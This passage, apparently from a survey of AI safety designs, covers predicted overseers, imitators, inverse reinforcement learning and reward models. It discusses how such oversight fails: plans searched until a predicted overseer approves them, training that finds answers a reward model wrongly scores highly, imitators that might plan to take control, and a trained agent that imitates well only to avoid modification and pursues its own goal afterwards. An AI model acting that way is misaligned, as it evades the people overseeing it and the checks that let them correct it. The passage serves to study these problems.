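A human overseer can stop an AI system from doing things she objects to, but she is slow and expensive and can watch only a limited number of systems at once. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed replacing her with a prediction. A system with a *predicted overseer* predicts what she would say about a plan and treats that as her answer. An *imitator* predicts what a person in its position would do, and does it.

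A wrong prediction in these designs produces a wrong action, rather than just a wrong number as in a poll. The accuracy the designs need therefore depends on which mistakes would do serious harm, and average scores like those of the digital twins are little help in identifying those mistakes.

### Predicted overseers

Paul Christiano, whose act-based systems Soares was criticising, described a predicted overseer in the mid-2010s. His essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital, a website about AI safety and mathematics, sets out the procedure. Suppose a trustee oversees a system that trades assets for a pension fund. Each time the system needs her judgement, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001 per cent. On heads, it sends her the details and she answers when she is ready. In either case, the system predicts what she would say if the coin came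 up heads, and acts on that prediction without waiting for her answer. If it needed her judgement a million times a day, it would send her about ten cases.

This gives her time to think about each case, so a committee or even an electorate could take her place. Her answers also become training data, and because the coin picks the cases, they are a representative sample of those the system decides using predictions.

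A fair sample, though, contains very few rare cases. If one decision in a million could ruin the fund, ten million decisions would include about ten of these. The trustee would see about 100 of the ten million, so her chance of seeing even one of the ten is about 1 in 10,000. Christiano expected capable systems to make up for this with other evidence. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect the speaker to object if the boxes are dropped, even without having seen that happen. But this inference takes the kind of background knowledge that makes a predictor more general.

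Christiano argued that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, and that sufficiently good predictors will therefore certainly exist by the time AI is broadly at human level. Even if he is right, this does not help a team that wants the predicted overseer as a safeguard before it builds an AGI.

In some jobs, the predictor might not have to be very good. A trustee who has two seconds to decide may not give the answer she would give after an hour's thought. Suppose her quick answers match her considered ones 85 per cent of the time, and a predictor matches the considered ones 90 per cent of the time. Replacing her looks like an improvement, and Christiano suggests testing whether it is one by recording real decisions and having people review them at length. But the test must also compare which decisions each gets wrong, because the predictor's errors could include one that ruins the fund.

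### Accuracy at the critical moments

In December 2015, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated such a design on Arbital. It started from a "genie", which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes as an AGI that carries out a series of limited orders from people. Christiano imagined a genie that is safe as long as it consults a person, then replaced nearly all the consultations with predictions and called the result a pseudo-genie. His weaker claim was that the pseudo-genie causes a catastrophe only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also have caused a catastrophe. His stronger claim was that, if the person behaves sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe that the original genie would have avoided.

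Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weaker claim with conditions. One complication was that a person who had really answered the last 99 questions would remember them, and might answer the next one differently from someone who had not. But he mainly doubted that most genies worth building would make reliably accurate predictions "at all the most critical junctures".

He argued against the stronger claim by imagining ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI system cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The system predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The person finds this mistake absurd, but the prediction was reasonable given the system's evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such sequences, would give red a probability of 10/11.

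The barrels stand for questions of value and philosophy on which equally intelligent people can disagree, so a more intelligent predictor would not necessarily do better. Bellot and colleagues proved a related limit: even complete records of an agent's decisions may not determine its next decision when conditions change. Yudkowsky took such cases as a reason to keep asking real people.

Christiano thought most such errors would be harmless. He argued that a system needs no subtle understanding of human values to predict that he would not give an order that kills him, and that predicting people as accurately as they predict one another would be "complete overkill" for his purpose. His standard is far lower than the exact imitation Yudkowsky discussed in 2018.

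Yudkowsky expected early systems to miss even that standard. With later systems, he was more worried about plans that would kill the person but that she would mistakenly approve, just as predicted. Suppose she would wrongly approve one in a million harmful plans. Nobody could show her ten million such plans, but a system could test that many against a prediction of her, and about ten would pass. Searching for plans that she is predicted to approve is therefore likely to find her rare mistakes, however accurate the predictor is. Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to avoid predicted objections, but said that a good design should never do this.

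They also disagreed about how much a safe system has to predict. Yudkowsky thought a cautious genie could make a burrito with few side effects and not have to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making in the long run. Christiano doubted that a system could avoid harm without predicting what its user would call harm. If Yudkowsky is right, a model of people for a limited task can have a much narrower scope. On Christiano's view, the model needs a wide scope for almost any task, although its predictions could still be coarse.

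### One objection in a hundred rounds

Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how reasonable predictions can add up to a disaster. Suppose that in about one round of decisions in 100, the trustee asks how much the fund owes, and that the fund will collapse if nobody ever asks. In any single round, the likeliest prediction is that she won't ask. A system that always acts on the likeliest prediction will therefore never hear the question. If the rounds are independent, the real trustee asks at least once in 100 rounds with probability

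1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The system can fix this by sampling her response from the predicted probabilities. If it gives the question a probability of 0.01 in each round, the question comes up at least once in 63 per cent of 100-round runs, just as it would with her. Always playing the most probable move made the chess programs stronger by removing occasional blunders, but here the same rule would remove the occasional question that serves as a safeguard.

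Christiano had mentioned a more cautious method of looking for instructions with at least a 1 per cent chance of a vigorous objection. In this example, a system that stopped for every such instruction would stop in every round. This would be safe, but would lose most of the time the predictions were meant to save.

Sampling works less well if the rounds depend on each other. Suppose the trustee always asks exactly once in 100 rounds, at a time nobody can foresee. If she has not asked before round *k*, the probability that she asks in that round is 1/(101 − *k*), which rises from 1 per cent in the first round to 50 per cent in round 99 and 100 per cent in the last. A predictor that keeps track of the earlier rounds can get this right, but one that gives her question a probability of 1 per cent every time will produce 100 silent rounds in 37 per cent of runs, which she would never do.

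Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the silence in round 100 is then a large prediction error, which is true. But he thought a predictor with gaps in its coverage would probably make this kind of error. There might also be no final round where the error becomes obvious, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

A predictor can also be calibrated and still miss almost every important case. Suppose one investment scheme in 100 is a fraud, and the trustee recognises and rejects every fraud and approves everything else. A predictor that cannot recognise fraud gives each scheme a 1 per cent chance of rejection. It is calibrated, and sampling decisions from it gives the right overall rejection rate, but it approves about 99 per cent of the frauds. To do better, it needs some of the trustee's skill at reading accounts.

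New kinds of scheme are harder still. A predictor that has been calibrated on every scheme so far may be badly wrong about the first one of a new type, just as the system that expects red balls in the tenth barrel is wrong.

### Imitators

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, discusses a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. This is attractive because the copycat never does anything the user wouldn't do. For instance, it won't secretly plan to take over the world unless the user would. If the user is bad at the task, the copycat could imitate her working with the help of other AI systems.

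This guarantee holds only if the imitation is exact. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds, succeeding in 95 per cent of trials and knocking them over in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as she does. Always stacking slowly would never match her behaviour, while always knocking the blocks over would match it in 5 per cent of trials, so the best imitation by that measure fails every time. The user wants a slow, successful stack, which the person never produces. An imitator that lacks some of a person's abilities may therefore copy her failures because they are easier, and it can become less useful as it scores higher for similarity.

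In 2019, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, asked whether imitating people might be enough to prevent dangerous AGI. He imagined a group of people living in a house with a computer. Researchers record what appears on the screen and what the people type, and train a system to type the same things with about the same probabilities. They run many copies of the system, at much faster than human speed, to monitor anyone who might build something dangerous. Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion copies would be enough, since that would allow one-to-one monitoring, and thought a thousand might be. A critic doubted that the copies could establish such control without risking a war.

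Cohen also described a version that asks for help when it is uncertain instead of at random. It considers many models of how the people behave, each weighted by the probability that it is correct. Before each action, it calculates how much it expects to learn from seeing what the people would do. If this exceeds a threshold ε, the people choose the action. Otherwise the system samples an action from the weighted average of its models.

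The amount the system expects to learn is the sum, over all the models, of each model's weight times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the models' weighted average. No term in the sum is negative, so the term for the correct model, with weight *w*, is at most ε whenever the system acts alone. The error of the system's predictions, measured by that model's divergence, is therefore at most ε/*w*. If ε is 0.001 and *w* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.01, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any set of actions is off by at most about 0.07. If *w* is one in a million, the limit on the error is 1,000, which is too high to guarantee anything about the predictions.

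This design handles the barrels better than random consultation does if some model with substantial weight predicts something other than red. The system then consults the person, because the answer would be informative. If all the likely models predict red, the system does not consult the person, and its prediction is wrong. The guarantee also assumes that one of the models is correct, and nobody can check what weight that model has.

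The people who step in also face the problem of the 99 questions. If they choose one action in a thousand, they remember almost none of the work and might have time to review only the last hundred actions. Cohen agreed with his critic that a perfect version would imitate someone who forgets everything between actions and relies on notes. Such a person can still do a lot, but probably writes worse programs than someone with a memory.

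A more recent proposal, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will show, meaning whatever process collected its training text. The user supplies an observation, and the model predicts what else the cameras would show in a world where that observation occurred. For example, the user might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for her report a year later. To predict the report, the model has to predict what she does during that year.

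The main danger that *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises is that the model may correctly predict that an AI system, perhaps a malicious one, would have written the text. Suppose a user asks for a solution, dated 2040, to a hard problem, and the model expects AI systems to write 30 per cent of the attempts by then and people to write the rest. If AI systems solve the problem 90 per cent of the time and people 5 per cent, AI systems will have written 0.27/(0.27 + 0.035), or about 89 per cent, of the correct solutions, so a user who asks for a correct solution will probably get a prediction of an AI system's work.

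The proposed remedy is to make the model predict people doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. This is hard to arrange, because the user can specify only observations. The model may still treat an AI system as a possible author of a paper that has a person's name on it.

### Planning well for the wrong goal

In the discussion of Soares's argument, Jessica Taylor said that a very accurate predictor of a person would be safe, but that an only somewhat accurate one might not be. She was thinking of a predictor that infers what a person wants and then plans how to get it, and which could be very good at planning but mediocre at working out the goal. It might predict plans well throughout training and then occasionally produce an excellent plan for something the person does not want.

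Suppose the trustee wants high returns but would never evict tenants to get them. If her past decisions never forced her to choose between the two, a predictor could model her as wanting only high returns. While the predictor is weak at planning, it will suggest ordinary shares, as she would. Once its planning improves, it may find that buying blocks of flats and evicting everyone is the most profitable plan, and wrongly predict that she would order this. The error would not show up in its score on her past decisions, which might even have improved.

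Park's simulated people and Peng's digital twins showed a mild version of this when they chose more profitably or answered more correctly than the real people. These errors did no harm because nobody acted on them, but they suggest that a model can be good at a task without knowing how the person it simulates would do it.

Taylor's claim that a very accurate predictor is safe holds only if the person it predicts is trustworthy and is the person the user meant to ask for. She must also remain trustworthy in the situation the system puts her in. An honest trustee may behave differently if she discovers that she is one of a million fast copies and has control of a country's pensions.

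### Whether a good imitator would arrive in time

A safe imitator offers little protection against dangerous AGI if the AGI is built first, and Cohen's critic thought it probably would be. An imitator accurate enough to be safe is a much more specific goal than an AGI of any kind, and it needs detailed, expensive data about people. An ordinary AGI needs to model people only as closely as its task requires, but the imitator also has to reproduce their quirks and the effects of old memories, because its designers do not know which details they can safely leave out.

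The critic added that a system might be dangerous without an accurate model of people. It could, for instance, be very good at engineering and know only that people have different aims from its own and will resist. Teams that built such systems could also put them to profitable work sooner and use the money to buy more computers. Cohen conceded that this last point was a good one.

He replied that both kinds of system face a similar modelling problem. An agent trying to take over the world must model the world, including people and how they would respond to being deceived. An imitator of a household must model a few people, including what they know about the world, but only in the situations they will actually meet. The agent must also predict how people would respond to all the plans it considers and rejects.

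This does narrow the imitator's job. People who review computer logs all day meet a fairly narrow range of situations, and the imitator never has to predict how they would run an intelligence agency. But an imitator that is supposed to stop others from building dangerous AGI would face determined opponents, who would try to put it in situations it had not seen. This reply therefore helps less as the imitator's duties widen. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also argues that a capable language model cannot predict an author without modelling her surroundings, though it can represent distant parts of the world in less detail.

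Chess went as the critic feared, with programs able to beat everyone long before any could match even half of people's moves. Language models are a better example for Cohen, because the imitators came first. Their developers got broad abilities by training them to predict text people had already written. But models trained only this way did not stay competitive for long, and developers now train the strongest ones further to give correct or helpful answers rather than human-like ones.

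### What an accurate imitator would contain

An accurate predictor of people may have to be able to plan, and some researchers worry that the part that plans could take over. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue against six versions of this and similar worries. They point out that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. They conclude that an advanced imitator is unlikely to take control and let everyone die, because it is likely to imitate people well and this would be a very poor imitation of a person.

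This is a good reason to expect an accurate imitator to be safe, but it does not show that a given imitator is accurate enough. As in Yudkowsky's example of the one-in-a-million message, an imitator could behave normally in every test and still do something disastrous later.

Among the worries Cohen and Hutter consider, one that Yudkowsky raised in 2023 is the closest to the supply claim. The worry is that if a system can simulate a person working out how to achieve a goal, some part of the system can itself work out how to achieve goals, and the best plan that part finds for its own goal may be to control people. Cohen and Hutter can accept that the system has this ability. They point out that the ability is there to reproduce human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, and that predicting people does not require a planner that would seize every available resource.

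A planning routine also has no effect on the world until something carries out its plan. If it is given the goal of manufacturing computers and a list of possible actions, such as sending emails and paying bills, it will return a list of emails and payments, but something else has to send and make them before any computers are built. When an imitator simulates a person's planning, it uses the result to predict what she will type next. Cohen and Hutter see no reason why it would act on the plan in any other way.

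Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the part of a predictor that decides what to think about might try to take control of the world's resources. Its decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to achieve with control of those resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has to learn what its choices do, and in its experience they have only affected the calculation it is working on. A model in which they also affect the outside world would be more complicated and no better at explaining that experience, so the part is unlikely to adopt it.

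One objection is that a good predictor of people already knows about the world, including computers like the one it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that this knowledge covers what the part actually does, but to choose between actions, the part would also need to know how each action it does not take would have changed the world. This seems convincing for a system that makes one prediction at a time and is scored on each. It seems less convincing for a system rewarded for the outcome of a long task, because such a system can observe the effects of its earlier actions. But that is no longer imitation learning, and Cohen and Hutter consider systems that plan over the long term a real danger.

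Cohen and Hutter also discuss a 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues. Applied to imitation, the argument is that training might produce an agent with its own goal, which would imitate people well during training to avoid being changed and pursue its goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that some other part of the network would have to do the imitating, and the agent would only approve the result. Approving takes no skill, so they think training should gradually remove the agent or put the network to better use. They admit that this reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. But even if the same parts of the network do both jobs, they expect training to improve the imitation and the agent's role to fade. They compare this to a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and music, which would gradually lose its skill at music if it were then trained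 only on pictures.

David Krueger, another safety researcher, had suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be simpler to learn than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn superhuman planning. Cohen replied that a superhuman planner would take extreme steps that no person in the data takes, so the data would immediately rule out such a planner. Krueger called this a very good argument but was not sure how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network that suddenly learns to plan and only later learns the limits and shortcuts of human planning. Until it learned those, it would be the kind of partly accurate predictor that Taylor worried about.

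Cohen and Hutter later replied that training rewards whichever explanation fits the data best, so an advanced system should move from the wrong kind of planning to the human kind. Krueger's worry still applies to a system used before that shift, and current tests may not be able to show whether the shift has happened.

None of this suggests that generality alone would make a predictor unsafe. An exact simulation of the mathematician could do everything she can do, and would be about as safe as she is if people treated it as they treat her. The predictor that could not recognise fraud had very little general ability, yet it approved 99 frauds in 100. Generality matters when a predictor misjudges what someone wants, because a better planner can do more harm by acting on the mistake. It also creates a security risk, since anyone who stole a predictor of everybody could ask it to imitate a skilled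 fraudster instead of the trustee.

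## Safety designs that infer what people want from how they act

An accurate prediction of a person includes their mistakes. If a pension trustee panics and sells shares whenever the market falls, a system that does what it predicts she would do will sell them too. Some researchers would prefer a system that infers her goal, perhaps to keep pensions secure, and pursues it more competently than she does.

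The main method for inferring what people want from their actions is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a system learns which actions produce the most reward. IRL starts with a person's actions and searches for the reward function that best explains them. Like Dennett's intentional stance, it assumes that people act as they do because they want something. It also needs a model of human behaviour that links goals to actions, because an action is evidence of a goal only if people with that goal tend to take it.

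### From choices to goals

The most common link is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that a person chooses option a is

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / Σ exp(β × value of b),

where the sum covers every available option b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the model predicts a split of 99.3 to 0.7 per cent at β = 5, and of 62 to 38 per cent at β = 0.5. When an action has later effects, its value includes the rewards the person can expect to collect afterwards.

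IRL uses the formula in reverse. From a split of 62 to 38, an observer can conclude that β times the difference in value is about 0.5. The options might differ in value by 1 with β at 0.5, or by 0.1 with β at 5. The choices fit both cases equally well, but for many purposes the observer doesn't need to know which is true. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so their ranking stays the same. Not knowing β would matter if the person chose carefully in some situations and carelessly in others.

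Systematic mistakes cause more trouble, because the Boltzmann model treats every mistake as random. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She relaxes until the last possible day, then does the work. A rational person who cared enough about the paper would write it on the first day. After six days of delay, an IRL program that models only random mistakes therefore assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. A program that also models people's tendency to overvalue immediate comfort never assigns a high probability to this.

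People easily allow for such mistakes. In an experiment from *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), participants watched a cartoon figure in a maze that wanted a red gem but used up a key too early and locked itself out. Participants recognised the figure's goal as soon as it opened the first door. A Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach. A model of someone who plans only a few steps ahead and occasionally makes a wrong move matched the participants' guesses better overall, though its designers had built it for puzzles of this kind.

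### Why a perfect predictor is not enough

In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), Christiano supposes that prediction is already solved. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to extract from this table any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was far from solved.

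To improve on the trustee, a system must know which of her actions are mistakes. Predicting her behaviour more accurately only brings the system closer to copying her. Ordinary training doesn't teach the system which actions are mistakes, because it only compares predictions with what she did, and her recorded actions aren't labelled as mistaken or correct. Christiano accepted that simple models of error work in narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He doubted they would work for designing a city or running a company, and thought describing people's mistakes would probably be no easier than describing their behaviour completely.

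Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and limitations. If her behaviour is π, a pair (p, R) explains it whenever

p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer knows the person's policy π completely and can already predict everything she does. Even so, every possible reward function is consistent with her behaviour under some planner. The proof needs only a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

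A pension trustee who sells in every crash might dislike uncertainty and be acting sensibly, or she might want large pensions and be panicking. She might even want her pensioners to be poor, but be bad at achieving it. With a suitable planner, meaning a model of how she turns goals into actions, each explanation predicts exactly the same trades in every possible market. Further observation therefore can't show which is right, even though a system that acted on the last explanation would ruin the fund.

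Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, does not identify the trustee's goals. Their argument assumes that simplicity means the length of the shortest program that expresses an explanation. One very short explanation is that she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and that the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. It needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce anyway. A realistic explanation is longer because it must also separate her biases from her goals. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little length, so an explanation in which she wants the opposite and always fails is almost as simple as the true one.

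This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely.

They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't provide. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. If the system assumes that the trustee is fairly good at getting what she wants, it can dismiss the idea that she wants pensioners to be poor, but it still has to decide whether she is cautious or panicking.

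The system could ask her, and once the market recovers she might admit that she panicked. Christiano's table would contain that answer too. But an answer is also behaviour, and it is evidence about her goals only if she is honest and understands herself. That assumption seems more plausible than most formulas for human error. A system that relied on it would have to predict what she would say after careful thought, which might take a good knowledge of finance and people. General intelligence would help with that prediction, but it could not show that her considered answer is the right standard.

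### How good a rough model has to be

Any practical model of a human will be partly wrong, and its accuracy at predicting behaviour may not show how wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99 per cent of days. A model that identifies her goal correctly but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it could easily score lower.

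A more detailed prediction might reveal the mistake. If she is studying for an exam, she will read the chapters on the syllabus and skip equally boring chapters that aren't on it. Steinhardt and Evans accept this reply, but warn that simpler models that left out the underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted better than models that included it.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulations to measure how much a wrong assumption about a person's irrationality affects the rewards an observer infers. When the observer knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had, the inferred rewards were sometimes more accurate than for a rational person and sometimes less. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced accuracy far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because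 she never notices a large one further off. The Boltzmann model then overestimates how much she values the small one.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data. Their simulated agents moved around small grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or prone to temptation, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network inferred the rewards from an agent's behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by relying on those inferences.

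| How the network modelled the agents | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned their planning from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from perfect planning, then learned biases and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learned biases and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

In the last row, the network did not start from the assumption that the agents were competent, and it learned almost nothing useful about their goals. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

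Learning the biases had its own drawback, because the network was a poor planner. For agents who planned perfectly, an exact planning formula recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, and the learned planners about 87 per cent. The same formula averaged only 71.9 per cent over all the agents. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need to combine learning from data with knowledge of specific human biases. They tested no real people, and neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019.

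Another approach assumes that people act sensibly on false beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a system that first learns what a person believes about the effects of her actions, using tasks with known goals. It then uses those beliefs to infer her goals in new tasks. One training task is too few, because anything she does in it is consistent with her believing that every action leads to the goal.

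Twelve people tried this method with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The beliefs the system inferred explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. The system could then help a player by working out where she expected a move to take the spacecraft and steering it there. The method avoids the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem partly because researchers supply the goals of the training tasks. Supplying goals for the trustee's whole life would be much harder.

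### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in a human model affect the goals inferred with it. They represented a goal as a set of numbers, θ, and measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions.

Hong and colleagues first show that, in tasks where actions vary continuously, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the person in every situation and still lead to a very wrong goal. The squared error in θ can exceed half its largest possible value. However, the proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

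Their second result applies if the logarithm of the probability of the person's actions, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This condition is called *strong log-concavity*. They then show that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

For instance, if c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The condition rules out people who become less likely to take an action as θ rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

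Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed their human model step by step from a near-perfect player to an imitation of the real ones, the inferred goal became more accurate, with no sudden failures. But the goal was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. The trustee wants many more things from a pension fund, and some of them may rarely affect her decisions.

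Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise using squared distance to measure how much two reward functions differ. If one function values two options at 0.01 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 0.01, the squared distance is tiny, but the best option under one function is the worst under the other. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

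With this measure, they prove that small errors about behaviour are guaranteed to cause only small errors in the inferred goal if and only if *very different goals always produce clearly different behaviour*. The Boltzmann model does not meet this condition, and neither does any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function. In the example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses the first option 50.25 per cent of the time under one reward function and 49.75 per cent under the other, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse her inferred preference.

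Misjudging what someone wants could matter a lot to them even when their choices are close to even. They may barely care which option they get, but they may also care a great deal and choose very carelessly. Their choices alone can't distinguish these cases, because they depend only on the difference in value multiplied by β, which measures how carefully the person chooses.

Skalse and Abate confirm that a wrong β is harmless if it is the only error. But even a tiny error in the *discount rate*, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step of delay, can be very harmful. This is because behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function, even when the human model is exactly right. If a traveller receives a bonus for entering a town and pays back the same amount, adjusted for delay, on leaving, her best route doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*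 (2026) gives the standard proof that behaviour alone cannot rule out such additions. The bonus and repayment cancel when the discount rate is right. If the rate is off by 0.001 and the bonus is a million, about 1,000 remains for each visit, which may be enough to change the route.

A slightly wrong belief about the effects of actions can cause the same kind of failure. Hong and colleagues had found that the harm from both kinds of error grows only in proportion to the error, but they assumed that the data single out one reward function, which excludes bonuses of this kind.

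The two papers are therefore compatible. If designers consider only a narrow family of goals, a rough human model can be good enough and improving it will usually help, but good predictions guarantee very little when any goal is allowed. Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case and do not show how often it occurs. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding troublesome goals from the set of possible goals, but the designers must then be confident that the person's real goal is still in the set.

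Work from 2026 mostly makes these limits more precise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an observer can't recover someone's preferences, beliefs and discount rate together from behaviour without further restrictions. Knowing one of them helps the observer infer the others. If a player clearly wants to win a game, for example, her choices reveal more about her beliefs.

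In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the observer knows only that her choices become nearly optimal on average, it can learn which option is best for her but not how much she values the rest. If she comes to choose in a Boltzmann-rational way with a known β, the observer can learn all the values, up to a constant, because she still sometimes picks options she likes less. For example, if she picks thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 and westerns 10, the observer can tell that she prefers comedies to westerns, which it couldn't if she always picked thrillers.

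### Reward models

The most widely used models of humans are *reward models*, which many developers use to train AI assistants. People see two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers train the reward model, a neural network, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

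The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. Scores of 3 and 2 give A a probability of 73 per cent, and so do scores of 103 and 102. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, comparisons therefore show only the differences between scores, and only for the kinds of answer people have compared. The survey traces the approach to economists' models of choice from the 1970s.

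Reward models, like other forms of IRL, have difficulty telling mistakes from preferences. If raters prefer confident answers even when these are wrong, an accurate reward model will score confidence highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower β for comparisons that a bias has probably distorted, so that they count for less. (Robots can also lower β when a person acts unexpectedly, which spreads the robot's predictions over more actions.) But deciding which preferences are biases still requires a normative assumption.

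Combining several people's preferences can also produce a pattern that no set of scores fits. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match each two-to-one majority, the preferred answer must score higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, but the differences A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses such a case to show that a reward model can fail even if it represents every difference between the answers perfectly. A more capable network would not help, but a model that predicted each rater separately could.

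Reward models make many mistakes even when they only have to pick the better of two answers. *BaseReward* (2025) compares models that judge answers about images as well as text. Three earlier models averaged 51, 70 and 71 per cent across the three categories of one benchmark, where guessing between two answers would score 50. The paper's new model improved on the previous best overall accuracy by 14.2 per cent.

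A harder text benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 cases on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of them contain one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model selects the best of several finished answers. High accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training an assistant, because the result also depends on how the developers train it. Like a search for plans that a predicted overseer will approve, training can also find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

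Whether a reward model needs skill in the material depends partly on how the raters judge that material. Suppose mathematicians compare pairs of proofs, one sound and one flawed, and pick the sound one 90 per cent of the time, regardless of which is clearer. In 80 per cent of the pairs, the sound proof is also the clearer one. A reward model with no mathematical ability that always picks the clearer proof will match their choice in 74 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). One that can check proofs, and so picks the sound one, will match it in 90 per cent. An assistant trained with the first model could learn to write clear proofs that are wrong.

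If the raters can't follow the proofs and go by clarity, the first model will predict their ratings better than the second. Mathematical skill helps a reward model only to the extent that the raters use it too. A model can therefore sometimes predict a judgement accurately without understanding the material, as with some of Centaur's predictions about code. A more informative test would compare reward models that can solve the problems with models that can't, using pairs in which the clearer proof is wrong and expert raters have rejected it.

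## Safety designs that bound human behaviour or leave people out

A robot that shares a room or a road with people has to predict where they will go, but its predictions can be rough if it allows for error and keeps its distance. Some safety researchers hope to use much the same approach in designs for far more capable AI systems. Others would prefer those systems to have as little information about people as possible.

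### Robots that detect their own bad predictions

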